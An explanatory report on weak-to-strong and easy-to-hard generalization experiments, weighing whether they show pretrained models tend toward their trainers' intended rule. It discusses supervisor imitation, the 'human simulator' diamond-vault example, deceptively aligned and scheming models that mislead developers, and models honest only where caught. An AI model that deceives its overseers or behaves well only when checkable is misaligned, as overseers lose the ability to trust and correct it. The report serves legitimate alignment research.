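# Weak-to-Strong and Easy-to-Hard Results as Evidence for Benign Default Generalization

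## What the two kinds of experiment measure

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than that model. Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when a model trained only on correctly answered easy problems does well on hard ones. Both matter for AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, because people may have to train systems whose work they cannot fully check. Some researchers draw the broader conclusion that models already tend toward what their trainers intend, perhaps in their values as well as their answers. How well the results support that conclusion depends a good deal on what the experiments measure and what they compare it with.

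### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labels

A large language model gets most of its ability from pretraining. Developers feed a neural network a very large amount of text and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Predicting text well requires a lot of information about what the text describes, so the network learns facts, languages and even some chess. The resulting base model continues text. It does not by default judge whether an answer to a science question is right, although it may have learned everything it needs to do so.

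Fine-tuning is a later and much shorter round of training that adapts the model to a task. The trainers collect examples and label each with the answer they want, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or the best move in a chess position. They then adjust the model to reduce the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, or it can bring out an ability the model already has, which researchers call elicitation. Much of the later argument depends on which of these is happening.

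Developers train chat assistants further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The supervisor is the person or machine that provides the labels or comparisons.

### When the supervisor is the weaker party

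As Ansh Radhakrishnan points out in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, supervised learning relies heavily on labelers who are better at the task than the model they are training. It will probably work less well when the model is better than the labelers. For example, if an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, its users may be unable to tell whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run, and they cannot check the assistant's own answers about the code either. These users' labels will contain mistakes, and a model that fits the labels closely will fit the mistakes too.

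Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prefers to describe the problem in terms of hard tasks. For example, there is a true answer to whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions, but the people training the agent may have no access to it. One response, called scalable oversight, is to strengthen the supervisor, for instance with AI assistants that point out flaws in the work under review. The other is to accept the weak supervision and hope that the model generalizes well from it, meaning that it extends what it learned in training to cases the training did not properly cover.

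That hope is hard to test directly because people can't grade a model on answers they can't judge. Both kinds of experiment get around this by using tasks that have an answer key and keeping part of the key out of training.

### The weak-to-strong procedure

The OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the system that is more capable than its supervisor. The procedure has four steps.

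1. The experimenters split a dataset in half, keeping items that share a question or premise together. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on one half, with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the other half. It has not trained on these items, so its mistakes on them are the kind it makes on fresh material.
3. The experimenters fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
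4. They fine-tune the same large pretrained model separately on correct labels. The result is the strong ceiling, the upper reference point.

They then score all three against the correct answers on a separate test set. Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student scores higher than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were chess puzzles, the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, and 22 language datasets that they converted to yes-or-no questions. The supervisor labels each chess puzzle with a single move, but its labels on the language datasets are probabilities, which also give the student some information about how sure the supervisor was.

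To put students and supervisors of different sizes on one scale, the paper defines the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, its student answers 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

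PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, although the gain is only one percentage point, and with a gap that narrow, a little noise in the test can change PGR a lot. The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches after one particular course of fine-tuning on correct labels. Burns and colleagues say that intuitively it should correspond to "everything the strong model knows", and in a December 2023 talk, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns loosely described it as the model trying its best. But the fine-tuning may leave some of the model's knowledge unused, and it may teach the model things it did not know before.

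### The easy-to-hard procedure

Easy-to-hard experiments train models on easy examples with correct labels. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran the fullest early version on openly available models. They used seven measures of difficulty. Six reflect difficulty for people, among them school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps in a solution. The seventh reflects difficulty for other models. For school science questions, grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and grade 8 as hard. For arithmetic word problems, easy meant two or three steps and hard meant six to eleven.

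The experimenters train a model on easy questions with correct answers and test it on hard questions only. They compare its score with two others: that of the same model trained on the same number of hard questions, again with correct answers, and that of the same model given no training examples at all and simply asked. "Training" is a broad term here. It includes placing eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which changes nothing inside the model. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

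SGR = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

If the untrained model gets 40% of the hard questions right, the easy-trained model 52% and the hard-trained model 55%, the SGR is 12/15, or 80%.

Burns and colleagues ran smaller experiments of the same type. In one, they fine-tuned models on chess puzzles below a difficulty cutoff and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. The ratings came from a chess website, which calculates them from people's attempts to solve the puzzles. They caution that a puzzle people find easy can be hard for a model, and vice versa. The language datasets have no difficulty ratings, so they graded each question by the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly along with every larger model.

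### Wrong labels and missing labels

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student gets labels for every kind of case, including hard ones, but some of the labels are wrong. In an easy-to-hard experiment, every label is correct, but only the easy cases are labeled. The weak supervisor's errors therefore train the student toward wrong answers, while easy-only training doesn't directly train it toward either right or wrong answers on hard cases.

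Human supervisors could be in either position, depending on whether they label every question as best they can or only the ones they are sure of. Burns and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which would be more relevant to the real problem. The two also overlap, since a weak supervisor will often be right on easy cases and wrong on hard ones.

PGR and SGR are not interchangeable because PGR measures improvement over the weak supervisor, while SGR measures improvement over the strong model before it has seen any examples. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, so the PGR is 0.5. If the strong model would have scored 70% without any examples, training on the weak labels closed only 5 points of the 20-point gap between that baseline and the ceiling, or a quarter of it. Hase and colleagues chose their baseline because a strong model with no training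 on the task can greatly outperform a weak model that has had some.

### Rules that fit the same labels

Training examples never fully determine what a model will do on other inputs. Many rules give the same answers on any finite set of examples but different answers on other cases, and a model that has learned any one of them will perform equally well in training.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary security system. An AI guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault, and it chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show afterwards. Its owners train it to answer whether the diamond is really still there, using situations simple enough that a person watching the video can be confident of the answer. Later the system faces cleverer plans, including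 some that interfere with the camera.

| Situation | What is true | What the supervisor would say |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond sits on its pedestal in plain view | Yes, it is there | Yes, it is there |
| Training: a thief carries it off on camera | No, it is gone | No, it is gone |
| New: a thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture | No, it is gone | Yes, it is there |

The AI could equally learn to report either where the diamond is or what a person would conclude from the video. Both rules give the same answers on the training cases, so they have the same loss, and more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the camera shows a false picture. Even then, the AI has the information needed to answer correctly, because it could not have predicted that picture without somehow representing the tampering.

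The intended rule is the one the trainers want the model to learn, here "say whether the diamond is there". Supervisor imitation is learning to predict what the supervisor would say, including any errors. Christiano and colleagues call a system that follows the intended rule a direct translator and a system that imitates the supervisor a human simulator. A model could learn other rules too. Paul Christiano's earlier post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers a model that answers in whatever way will score well, and is therefore honest only where its trainers could catch a bad answer.

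Since the labels do not determine which of these rules the model learns, something else must. It might be the concepts the network learned in pretraining, the amount each rule would require the network to change, or some detail of the training method. This report uses "default generalization" to mean the way a model extends its training to new cases when trainers do nothing special to steer it. The weak-to-strong experiments test this with plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, which Burns and colleagues call naive. They also tried altered training methods, and gains from those are evidence about what steering can achieve.

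The diamond example assumes that the supervisor labels every training case correctly, so it is an easy-to-hard problem and both rules fit the training data equally well. When the labels contain mistakes, imitation fits them better. If a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student that followed the intended rule perfectly would contradict 40% of its training labels, while a perfect imitator would contradict none. A student that beats its supervisor has therefore moved away from the rule that best fits its training data. Burns said in the talk that he had conflicting intuitions about what to expect, because giving the answer it knows seems natural for a strong model, but the training rewards it for copying the weak one.

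An accuracy score shows only indirectly which rule a student has learned. A student that agrees with its supervisor on every test question has a PGR of 0, but a PGR between 0 and 1 is compatible with different levels of agreement. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the supervisor gets 60 right, the student 75, and the strong ceiling model 90, so that PGR is 0.5. The student might have kept all 60 right answers and corrected 15 of the 40 wrong ones. It would then agree with its supervisor on 85 questions and repeat 25 of its errors. Or it might have corrected 25 errors and introduced 10 of its own, and would then agree on 65 questions and repeat only 15 errors. Burns and colleagues therefore also report how often student and supervisor agree, and how often they agree when the supervisor is wrong.

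All of these measurements need the answer key. Christiano had earlier asked, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, whether a model trained to be honest where people can check its answers would stay honest where they cannot. The experiments address that question by treating checkable answers as uncheckable during training. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, said in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that using the approach on tasks with no answer key means taking, to some extent, a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he was not a fan of doing so.

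## The argument from the results to good default generalization

Anyone who wants to rely on these results for tasks that nobody can grade has to argue that the results carry over from the tasks in the experiments. The full argument has five premises.

1. Strong students do better than the weak supervisors that labeled their data, and models trained on easy problems do well on hard ones.
2. The training labels did not single out the better rule, because other rules fitted them as well or better.
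3. So something in the pretrained model made the difference.
4. That something favors the intended rule, on other tasks as well as the ones in the experiments.
5. It also does so for a model's values, and when the gap in ability between supervisor and student is much larger.

If all five are true, trainers can roughly indicate what they want and expect a model to generalize much as they would wish, including to situations they could not have judged themselves. On this benign reading of the results, pretrained models tend to adopt the intended rule, including when it concerns values.

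### What supports each premise

Premise 1 is a measurement, and the experiments support it for many of the tasks they used. But the conclusion is about default generalization, so only results from plain fine-tuning count toward it. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), for example, two researchers spent seven days working on four of the most promising methods from earlier research and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. That result depended on a week of steering, so it doesn't show how the models generalize by default.

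Premise 2, that the labels did not single out the better rule, is true partly by construction, since imitating the supervisor fits easy, correct labels as well as the better rule does and fits a weak supervisor's labels better. But it also depends on which rules the student can learn. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and makes its mistakes at random. The student cannot predict which labels will be wrong, so no rule it can learn will agree with more than about 80% of new labels, and the correct rule reaches that figure. The labels then favor the intended rule over every other rule the student could learn, so we need not assume that pretrained models are biased toward any rule. Real supervisors' mistakes are only partly regular, so how far premise 2 holds will vary by supervisor.

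Premise 3 is an inference by elimination, and researchers can test it by varying the amount of pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using publicly released snapshots from throughout the pretraining of two models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They froze each snapshot, added a single trainable layer, and trained that layer on a much smaller model's judgments of which replies were more helpful or more harmless. The resulting student essentially failed to beat its smaller supervisor with roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots, but it succeeded with later ones, and the gains then leveled off. Students also did better when a simple linear classifier could already detect the relevant concept in the snapshot's internal activity. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, how well the classifier could do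 this accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance.

This is good evidence that the student needs something from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that pretraining makes a model more likely to learn the truth than its supervisor's errors, because a model at the start of pretraining would probably do badly even with correct labels. In Yao and colleagues' mathematical model, a student with no pretraining fails even when every label is correct. They also acknowledge theoretical work in which students beat their supervisors without pretraining, for instance through strong regularization (constraints that keep the learned rule simple). So pretraining may be the main reason students beat their supervisors in language models, but it isn't the only possible one.

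The experiments can show that students moved toward the intended rule on particular tasks, but premise 4 extrapolates to other tasks. Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their setup may have produced better results than future models would. The first is pretraining leakage. The pretraining data contained human-level performance on much of what they tested, such as simple science questions, which makes that ability easier to bring out, whereas future models may have abilities that no text displays. The second is that nobody had trained their students to predict what small language models say, whereas a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say. The experiments may therefore have made the intended rule unusually easy to learn and imitation unusually hard.

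Both parts of premise 5 are extrapolations. Some of the language datasets cover ethics, but they test whether a student answers questions correctly, not whether it acts on the answers. Experimenters can test larger gaps only where there is an answer key.

### How strongly its proponents put it

Burns and colleagues offered the core of the argument as a reason to expect weak-to-strong generalization. If a model can write complicated code, they reasoned, it should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then needs only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this as the typical starting assumption of work in the area. Burns and colleagues found their results highly encouraging, but also took them as evidence that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further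 work.

Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought". They hypothesize that a small amount of easy data brings out knowledge the model already has, at all levels of difficulty, possibly because the training encourages the model to rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true. They could test only questions that people had already labeled reliably, so the finding may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific ones. They also could not check whether the test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data, so the models may have memorized some of the right answers. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for general readers, Hase (2024) writes that developers might save a lot of time and money on expert labels in fields such as medicine and law.

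Others have used the results in larger disputes. For example, the researcher Alex Turner cited the weak-to-strong experiments in arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about alignment.

The case for good values usually starts from pretraining. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, made it in a December 2025 talk on how human-like the motivations of safe AI need to be. He was responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a messy set of alien drives. They compare training to natural selection, which favored humans who reproduced but did not make them care about spreading their genes. Carlsmith replies that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a motive. A model pretrained on human writing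 plausibly represents concepts such as good and bad, so these are at least available to shape its preferences. He adds that turning such models into reasonable assistants has not been very hard so far.

A model may not end up motivated by the concepts available to it, and Carlsmith does not claim that it will be. He thinks alien motives remain plausible and says that how human-like AI is remains an empirical question. His main reply to the book would hold even if AI motives turned out somewhat alien, because an AI with such motives might still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

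In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes a related argument that he credits to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. People generally find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. A model that has learned people's preferences could therefore apply them to things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes objects that this assumes the model is robustly motivated to respect those preferences. An AI that keeps discovering new ideas and options on its own will keep changing the circumstances in which its motives operate, and motives that worked in training may not survive those changes. This doesn't happen in a weak-to-strong experiment, where the student answers a fixed set of questions.

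A model can also fully understand what its trainers want without wanting it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that neural networks' bias toward simple solutions helps a model keep acting smart outside its training more than it helps the model keep acting on human values. It also argues that misunderstanding the supervisors is not the main obstacle. If so, we can learn little about a student's values from its accuracy, even when the student is far more accurate than its supervisor.

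Researchers can study value generalization directly. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, fine-tuned four open base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. They then measured how each model's choices shifted across 66 values, in scenarios where two values called for different actions. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would shift the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the models' internal activity as they applied the values was a better predictor, at 0.45. So the meaning of the trained value does not easily tell us what else will change. Accuracy on science questions or chess puzzles is even less direct evidence. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports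 a discouraging result: an extra stage of training meant to instill good behavior had effects in tests close to the training material, but these faded in more realistic tests.

### A modest version and a strong version

The modest version of the argument is that oversight can work with worse labels than one might have feared. A supervisor can get a fair number of answers wrong, or label only the easy cases, and still get a model that does better than its labels. This version requires only that the model learn the intended rule on tasks reasonably like the ones in the experiments. Someone still has to supervise and check the results where possible.

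The strong version of the argument is that oversight during training may be unnecessary. If pretrained models reliably tend toward what their trainers intend, a rough indication of that intent is enough, and nobody needs to check the hard cases. This version depends on premise 5 and on premise 4 holding for tasks in general.

The same PGR can look very different from these two positions. In the earlier example with scores of 60%, 75% and 90%, the student makes 25 errors on 100 questions, compared with its supervisor's 40, which is an improvement for anyone who has only that supervisor. But it makes 15 more errors than the ceiling model. If those extra errors fall mostly on questions where the supervisor is consistently mistaken, nobody will be equipped to notice them.

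Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) shows that optimism does not require the strong version of the argument. Leike is more optimistic about alignment than ever, largely because simple interventions, such as adding training data that targets a specific kind of misbehavior, have worked very well on recent models. Their success is evidence about how well models can be steered, and it comes from models whose outputs people can still read and understand. Leike calls aligning models whose actions people cannot understand an unsolved problem.

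### The assumptions Burns and colleagues list

Burns and colleagues wanted to use weak-to-strong methods for a particular purpose. Developers would align one model well enough for it to do alignment research, test it thoroughly, and then have it work out how to align much more capable systems. In an appendix they list the main assumptions behind this plan:

- Pretrained base models are not deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. The plan assumes that base models will be highly intelligent but without long-term goals, and so will have no reason to do this.
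- The concepts that trainers elicit are robust to optimization, or do not need to be. If developers train a system to satisfy an elicited notion of "safe", for instance, it may find outputs that score well without being safe.
- The concepts that matter are natural to the model. It has some concept, such as honesty, that it extends in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does, and trainers can feasibly bring that concept out.
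- Progress is gradual enough that somewhat superhuman models are around for long enough to finish the work.
- Moderately superhuman models are good enough to do that work, so the supervision has to bridge only a limited gap. Their example is four orders of magnitude of effective compute.
- Developers do not have to settle hard philosophical questions about human values before they can avoid the most catastrophic outcomes.

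They add that the list is incomplete and that they do not think these assumptions necessarily hold by default.

The assumption about natural concepts is essentially premise 4 applied to the concepts that matter most for safety. The experiments provide some evidence on it but almost none on deceptive alignment, because a model that answered well only to pass the test would get the same accuracy score. Carlsmith makes a similar point about scheming, in which a model deliberately misleads its developers to pursue its own goals. A schemer would try to make researchers mispredict how it will generalize, so they need to rule out scheming some other way before they can trust generalization experiments.

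### How much a positive result should change anyone's mind

A result favors one hypothesis over another only if it was less likely on the other. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | benign reading) / P(result | rival explanation)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio between the benign reading and its two main rivals. One rival is that the task was already salient to the student, so light training or a simple prompt would have been enough to bring it out. The other is that the supervisor's errors had too little pattern for the student to imitate, so it mostly learned the right answers.

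Both rivals also predict that students will beat their supervisors. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a positive PGR is 0.95 on the benign reading and 0.90 on a rival. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who initially gave each reading a 50% probability should raise the benign reading to about 51.4% after one positive result. Twenty independent positive results would give a ratio of only about 2.9, and twenty datasets tested with one family of models are far from independent.

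The same result, a clearly positive PGR, can be strong evidence against a different hypothesis, that students simply learn to copy their supervisors. If the probability of such a result under that hypothesis is 0.05, the likelihood ratio in favor of the benign reading is 19. The ratios for both rival readings are almost as high, so the experiments are strong evidence against the fear that a strong model always copies its supervisor, but they do little to explain why it doesn't.

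Carlsmith complains that some pessimists treat every alignment failure as important evidence but learn nothing from the successes. He is right that this is inconsistent, because if a failure would have lowered one's confidence, a success has to raise it. But the two changes need not be the same size. With the numbers above, the chance of no gain is 0.05 on the benign reading and 0.10 on the rival. A failure would have cut someone's confidence in the benign reading from 50% to 33%, while a success raises it by less than two points. A skeptic who expected a positive PGR can therefore treat it as weak evidence and still say that a negative one would have mattered.

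Skeptics sometimes concede that experimental results are slightly encouraging. A related experiment, *Emergent Misalignment*, found that models trained to write flawed code also began to behave badly in other ways, which suggests that good behaviors might occur together too. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls this a positive but minor update, a sign that relatively weak AI systems may be more useful than expected before capabilities become dangerous. Similarly, Evan Hubinger holds in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that little evidence so far rules out alignment being very difficult.

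### Where the readings predict different results

Experiments are more informative under conditions where the explanations predict different results. Experimenters can make the supervisor's errors easier to copy, for example by having them follow a simple, regular pattern. They can also choose a task with little like it in the student's pretraining data.

| Explanation of the gains | If the errors become easy to imitate | If the task is unfamiliar |
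|---|---|---|
| Benign reading: the model leans toward the intended rule | The student should still beat its supervisor by a good margin | Most of the gain should remain |
| Salience: the task was already easy to bring out | The gain should shrink if the pattern of errors becomes more salient than the task | The gain should shrink a lot |
| Error imitation: the errors were hard to copy | The gain should mostly disappear | Unfamiliarity alone should matter little, as long as the errors stay hard to predict |

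These tests could move the odds much further. Suppose the chance that a student still recovers at least half the gap after the errors have become easy to copy is 0.6 on the benign reading, and 0.1 if the gains came from errors being hard to imitate. If the student recovers that much, the likelihood ratio is 6, which raises someone's confidence in the benign reading from 50% to about 86%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.9, which lowers their confidence from 50% to about 31%.

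The model must be capable of the unfamiliar task. Otherwise the ceiling will also be low, and a poor student score will show only that the model lacks the ability. The most useful tasks are those the model does poorly when only prompted but well after fine-tuning on correct labels. Even then, some of the improvement may come from the model learning something new.

The explanations are also compatible. The task may be easy to elicit from the student and the supervisor's errors hard for it to copy, in which case making either condition less favorable will remove part of the gain. A defender of the benign reading can also agree that salience explains the results so far, and add that pretraining on human writing makes most of what trainers care about salient. The dispute is then over how much pretraining makes salient, and results on unfamiliar tasks are much better evidence on that than further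 gains on familiar ones.

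## What weak-to-strong experiments have found

Strong students usually beat their weak supervisors, but how much they gain depends heavily on the task. Burns and colleagues found a positive PGR for almost every pairing of student and supervisor in their GPT-4-family models. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered a good part of the gap on language questions. It recovered much less on chess when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, and very little on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

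### Language questions, chess puzzles and preferences

On the 22 language datasets, the median PGR was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than its supervisor. For the largest students, it was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is encouraging for alignment, since models will probably keep getting more capable while the people supervising them stay much the same.

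Chess showed the opposite trend, with PGR falling as the student grew for any given supervisor. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the larger models were already fairly good at the puzzles before fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning than before, though such a student may still have a positive PGR.

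On the ChatGPT comparisons, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were fairly close in size. This task is the closest to the training developers use to align chat assistants. Burns and colleagues say it is still unexplained why results were poor on this task but good on language questions.

| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | As the student grows | What helped most |
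|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero to above 40% | Falls | Bootstrapping |
| ChatGPT comparisons | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Changes little | Extra training on the dialogues, without the raters' choices |

If pretrained models generally tended to adopt the intended rule, we would expect more even results than these. "Plain" fine-tuning also involves choices, such as how long to train. The students went through the language data twice, the chess puzzles five times and the comparisons once. Students far ahead of their supervisors tended to pick up more of the supervisor's errors as training went on.

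### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward its supervisor's answer even where that answer is wrong. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a pull toward the answer that the student itself currently favors:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to example x is yes, f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, a standard loss that is lowest when the student's probability equals the target. The first term is ordinary training on weak labels, and the second rewards the student for becoming more confident in its current answers. The weight α sets the balance between them.

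This is equivalent to training on a single blended label, (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂(x). If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, plain fine-tuning would pull the student down toward 30%. With α at 0.75, and the student's "yes" counted as 1, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which pulls the student slightly up instead. Once α passes 0.5, the blended label is always closer to the student's answer than to the opposite one, however sure the supervisor is of the opposite answer.

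Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early on, and the largest students later mainly reinforce their own answers. The rounding also uses a little outside information. The experimenters had balanced the datasets so that about half the answers were yes, and they set the cutoff so that half of each batch counted as yes. This cutoff made little difference for most pairings but helped a lot in a few.

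With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student came close to GPT-3.5-level performance on the language tasks. However, the loss was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and on some datasets it had no effect or lowered performance.

The added term contains no information about which answers are right, so it can help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. The result is therefore good evidence that the largest models already had most of the knowledge they needed. But the same term would reinforce a student's mistakes on a task where its initial answers were wrong. Adding the term is also a form of steering, and the size of its effect shows how much of the recoverable gap default training had left.

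Burns and colleagues found the confidence loss after trying many other methods. They got no improvement from several standard ways of keeping a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained state, from losses designed for noisy labels, or from averaging the model's weights over training. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. They had not tuned all of these methods carefully, so some might do better with more tuning. They also checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to guard against fitting the methods to the tests.

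### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones. A weak model labels data for a slightly stronger model, which then labels data for an even stronger one, and so on up to the largest model. The idea is old in alignment, and some plans for aligning very capable systems depend on something like it.

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess with two intermediate models and three rounds of training, each on 50,000 new puzzles. PGR improved, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between supervisor and student grew, whereas it had flattened out with plain fine-tuning. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the ChatGPT comparisons.

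Burns and colleagues think this makes sense, because PGR on chess was high across small gaps and low across large ones, while the other tasks had no such pattern. But simple arithmetic suggests that small steps should help a little on any task. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, the ceilings for three successively larger models are 70%, 80% and 90%, and each round recovers 10% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Training the largest model directly would bring it to 63%. Training the three models in turn would give 61%, then 62.9%, then about 65.6%, for an overall PGR of 19% instead of 10%. The lack of improvement on the ChatGPT comparisons suggests that the later rounds recovered a smaller share of the gap than the first. Perhaps the errors that remain after one round of training are ones that the next model also tends to copy.

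### Replications on open models

OpenAI's models and comparison data are private, so other researchers have repeated the experiments on models that anyone can download. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B (eight billion) on 25 language datasets, including those from the original paper. Every model was already almost perfect on four of the datasets, and the student outperformed its supervisor on all of the other 21.

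This is a solid replication of the basic effect, but its evidence about defaults is qualified because EleutherAI's standard training included the confidence loss, with α at 0.5. In a direct comparison, the confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), so plain fine-tuning would probably have produced similar results. EleutherAI notes that models of roughly these sizes also gained little from the confidence loss in the original experiments.

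EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel the data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve the results, and neither did several other changes. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It adds that someone would still have to use a better signal than ordinary human supervision to check that a model had generalized as intended.

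Other teams have seen the added methods do worse than plain fine-tuning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews, using labels from a 0.5B model. Plain fine-tuning recovered about 53% of the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling, compared with 27% for the confidence loss and 36% for bootstrapping. The gap was less than two percentage points, though, so these differences amount to fractions of a point.

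PGR becomes almost meaningless when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is smaller still. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on six public datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, using one Llama and one Qwen student. PGRs from plain fine-tuning ranged from about −89% to about 1,000%. The highest came from a student that beat its supervisor by only 0.82 percentage points, about ten times the ceiling model's lead over that supervisor.

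The raw gains are easier to interpret. All six Llama students beat their supervisors, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, but three of the six Qwen students did worse than theirs, one by 3.1 points. Although the Llama results look better than OpenAI's 10%, they are hard to compare with it because Le and colleagues used a much smaller gap between the models. Their Llama student had also already been trained as a chat assistant, so it had probably learned a lot about which replies people prefer.

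### What happens as the gap widens

The experiments cannot include a supervisor as far behind its student as people may one day be behind AI systems, so how PGR changes as the gap widens matters more than any single PGR. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) measured this trend in image recognition, with a strong vision model called DINO as the student and AlexNet, a much older network, as the supervisor. Liu and Alahi retrained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time to produce supervisors of differing accuracy, then trained the same student on each one's labels. PGR was substantial when the supervisor was close to the student's ceiling of 74% accuracy, and it fell steadily as the gap widened.

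This is compatible with the language results, where PGR rose with the size of the student, because Liu and Alahi widened the gap by changing only the supervisor. Weaker supervisors also gave lower PGRs on OpenAI's language tasks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern in training chat models, where a 7B student improved more with a 7B supervisor than with a 1.5B one.

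The case more relevant to alignment is a fixed supervisor with an improving student. In that case, PGR rose on language questions, changed little on preferences and fell on chess. Nobody has shown which trend would hold for tasks beyond human ability. Even a constant PGR would not be reassuring, because the student could still fall further below its ceiling. If the supervisor stays at 60% while the ceiling rises from 80% to 95%, a student with a PGR of 50% improves from 70% to 77.5%, but its shortfall grows from 10 points to 17.5.

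Several supervisors can do better than one. Liu and Alahi gave the student several supervisors, each specialized in part of the task. They used the student's current answers to choose which supervisor to trust on each image, and discarded labels that looked unreliable. This improved on a single supervisor by more than 15%. Jeon and colleagues had the student learn how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, even though it had no correct labels.

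### Unfamiliar data

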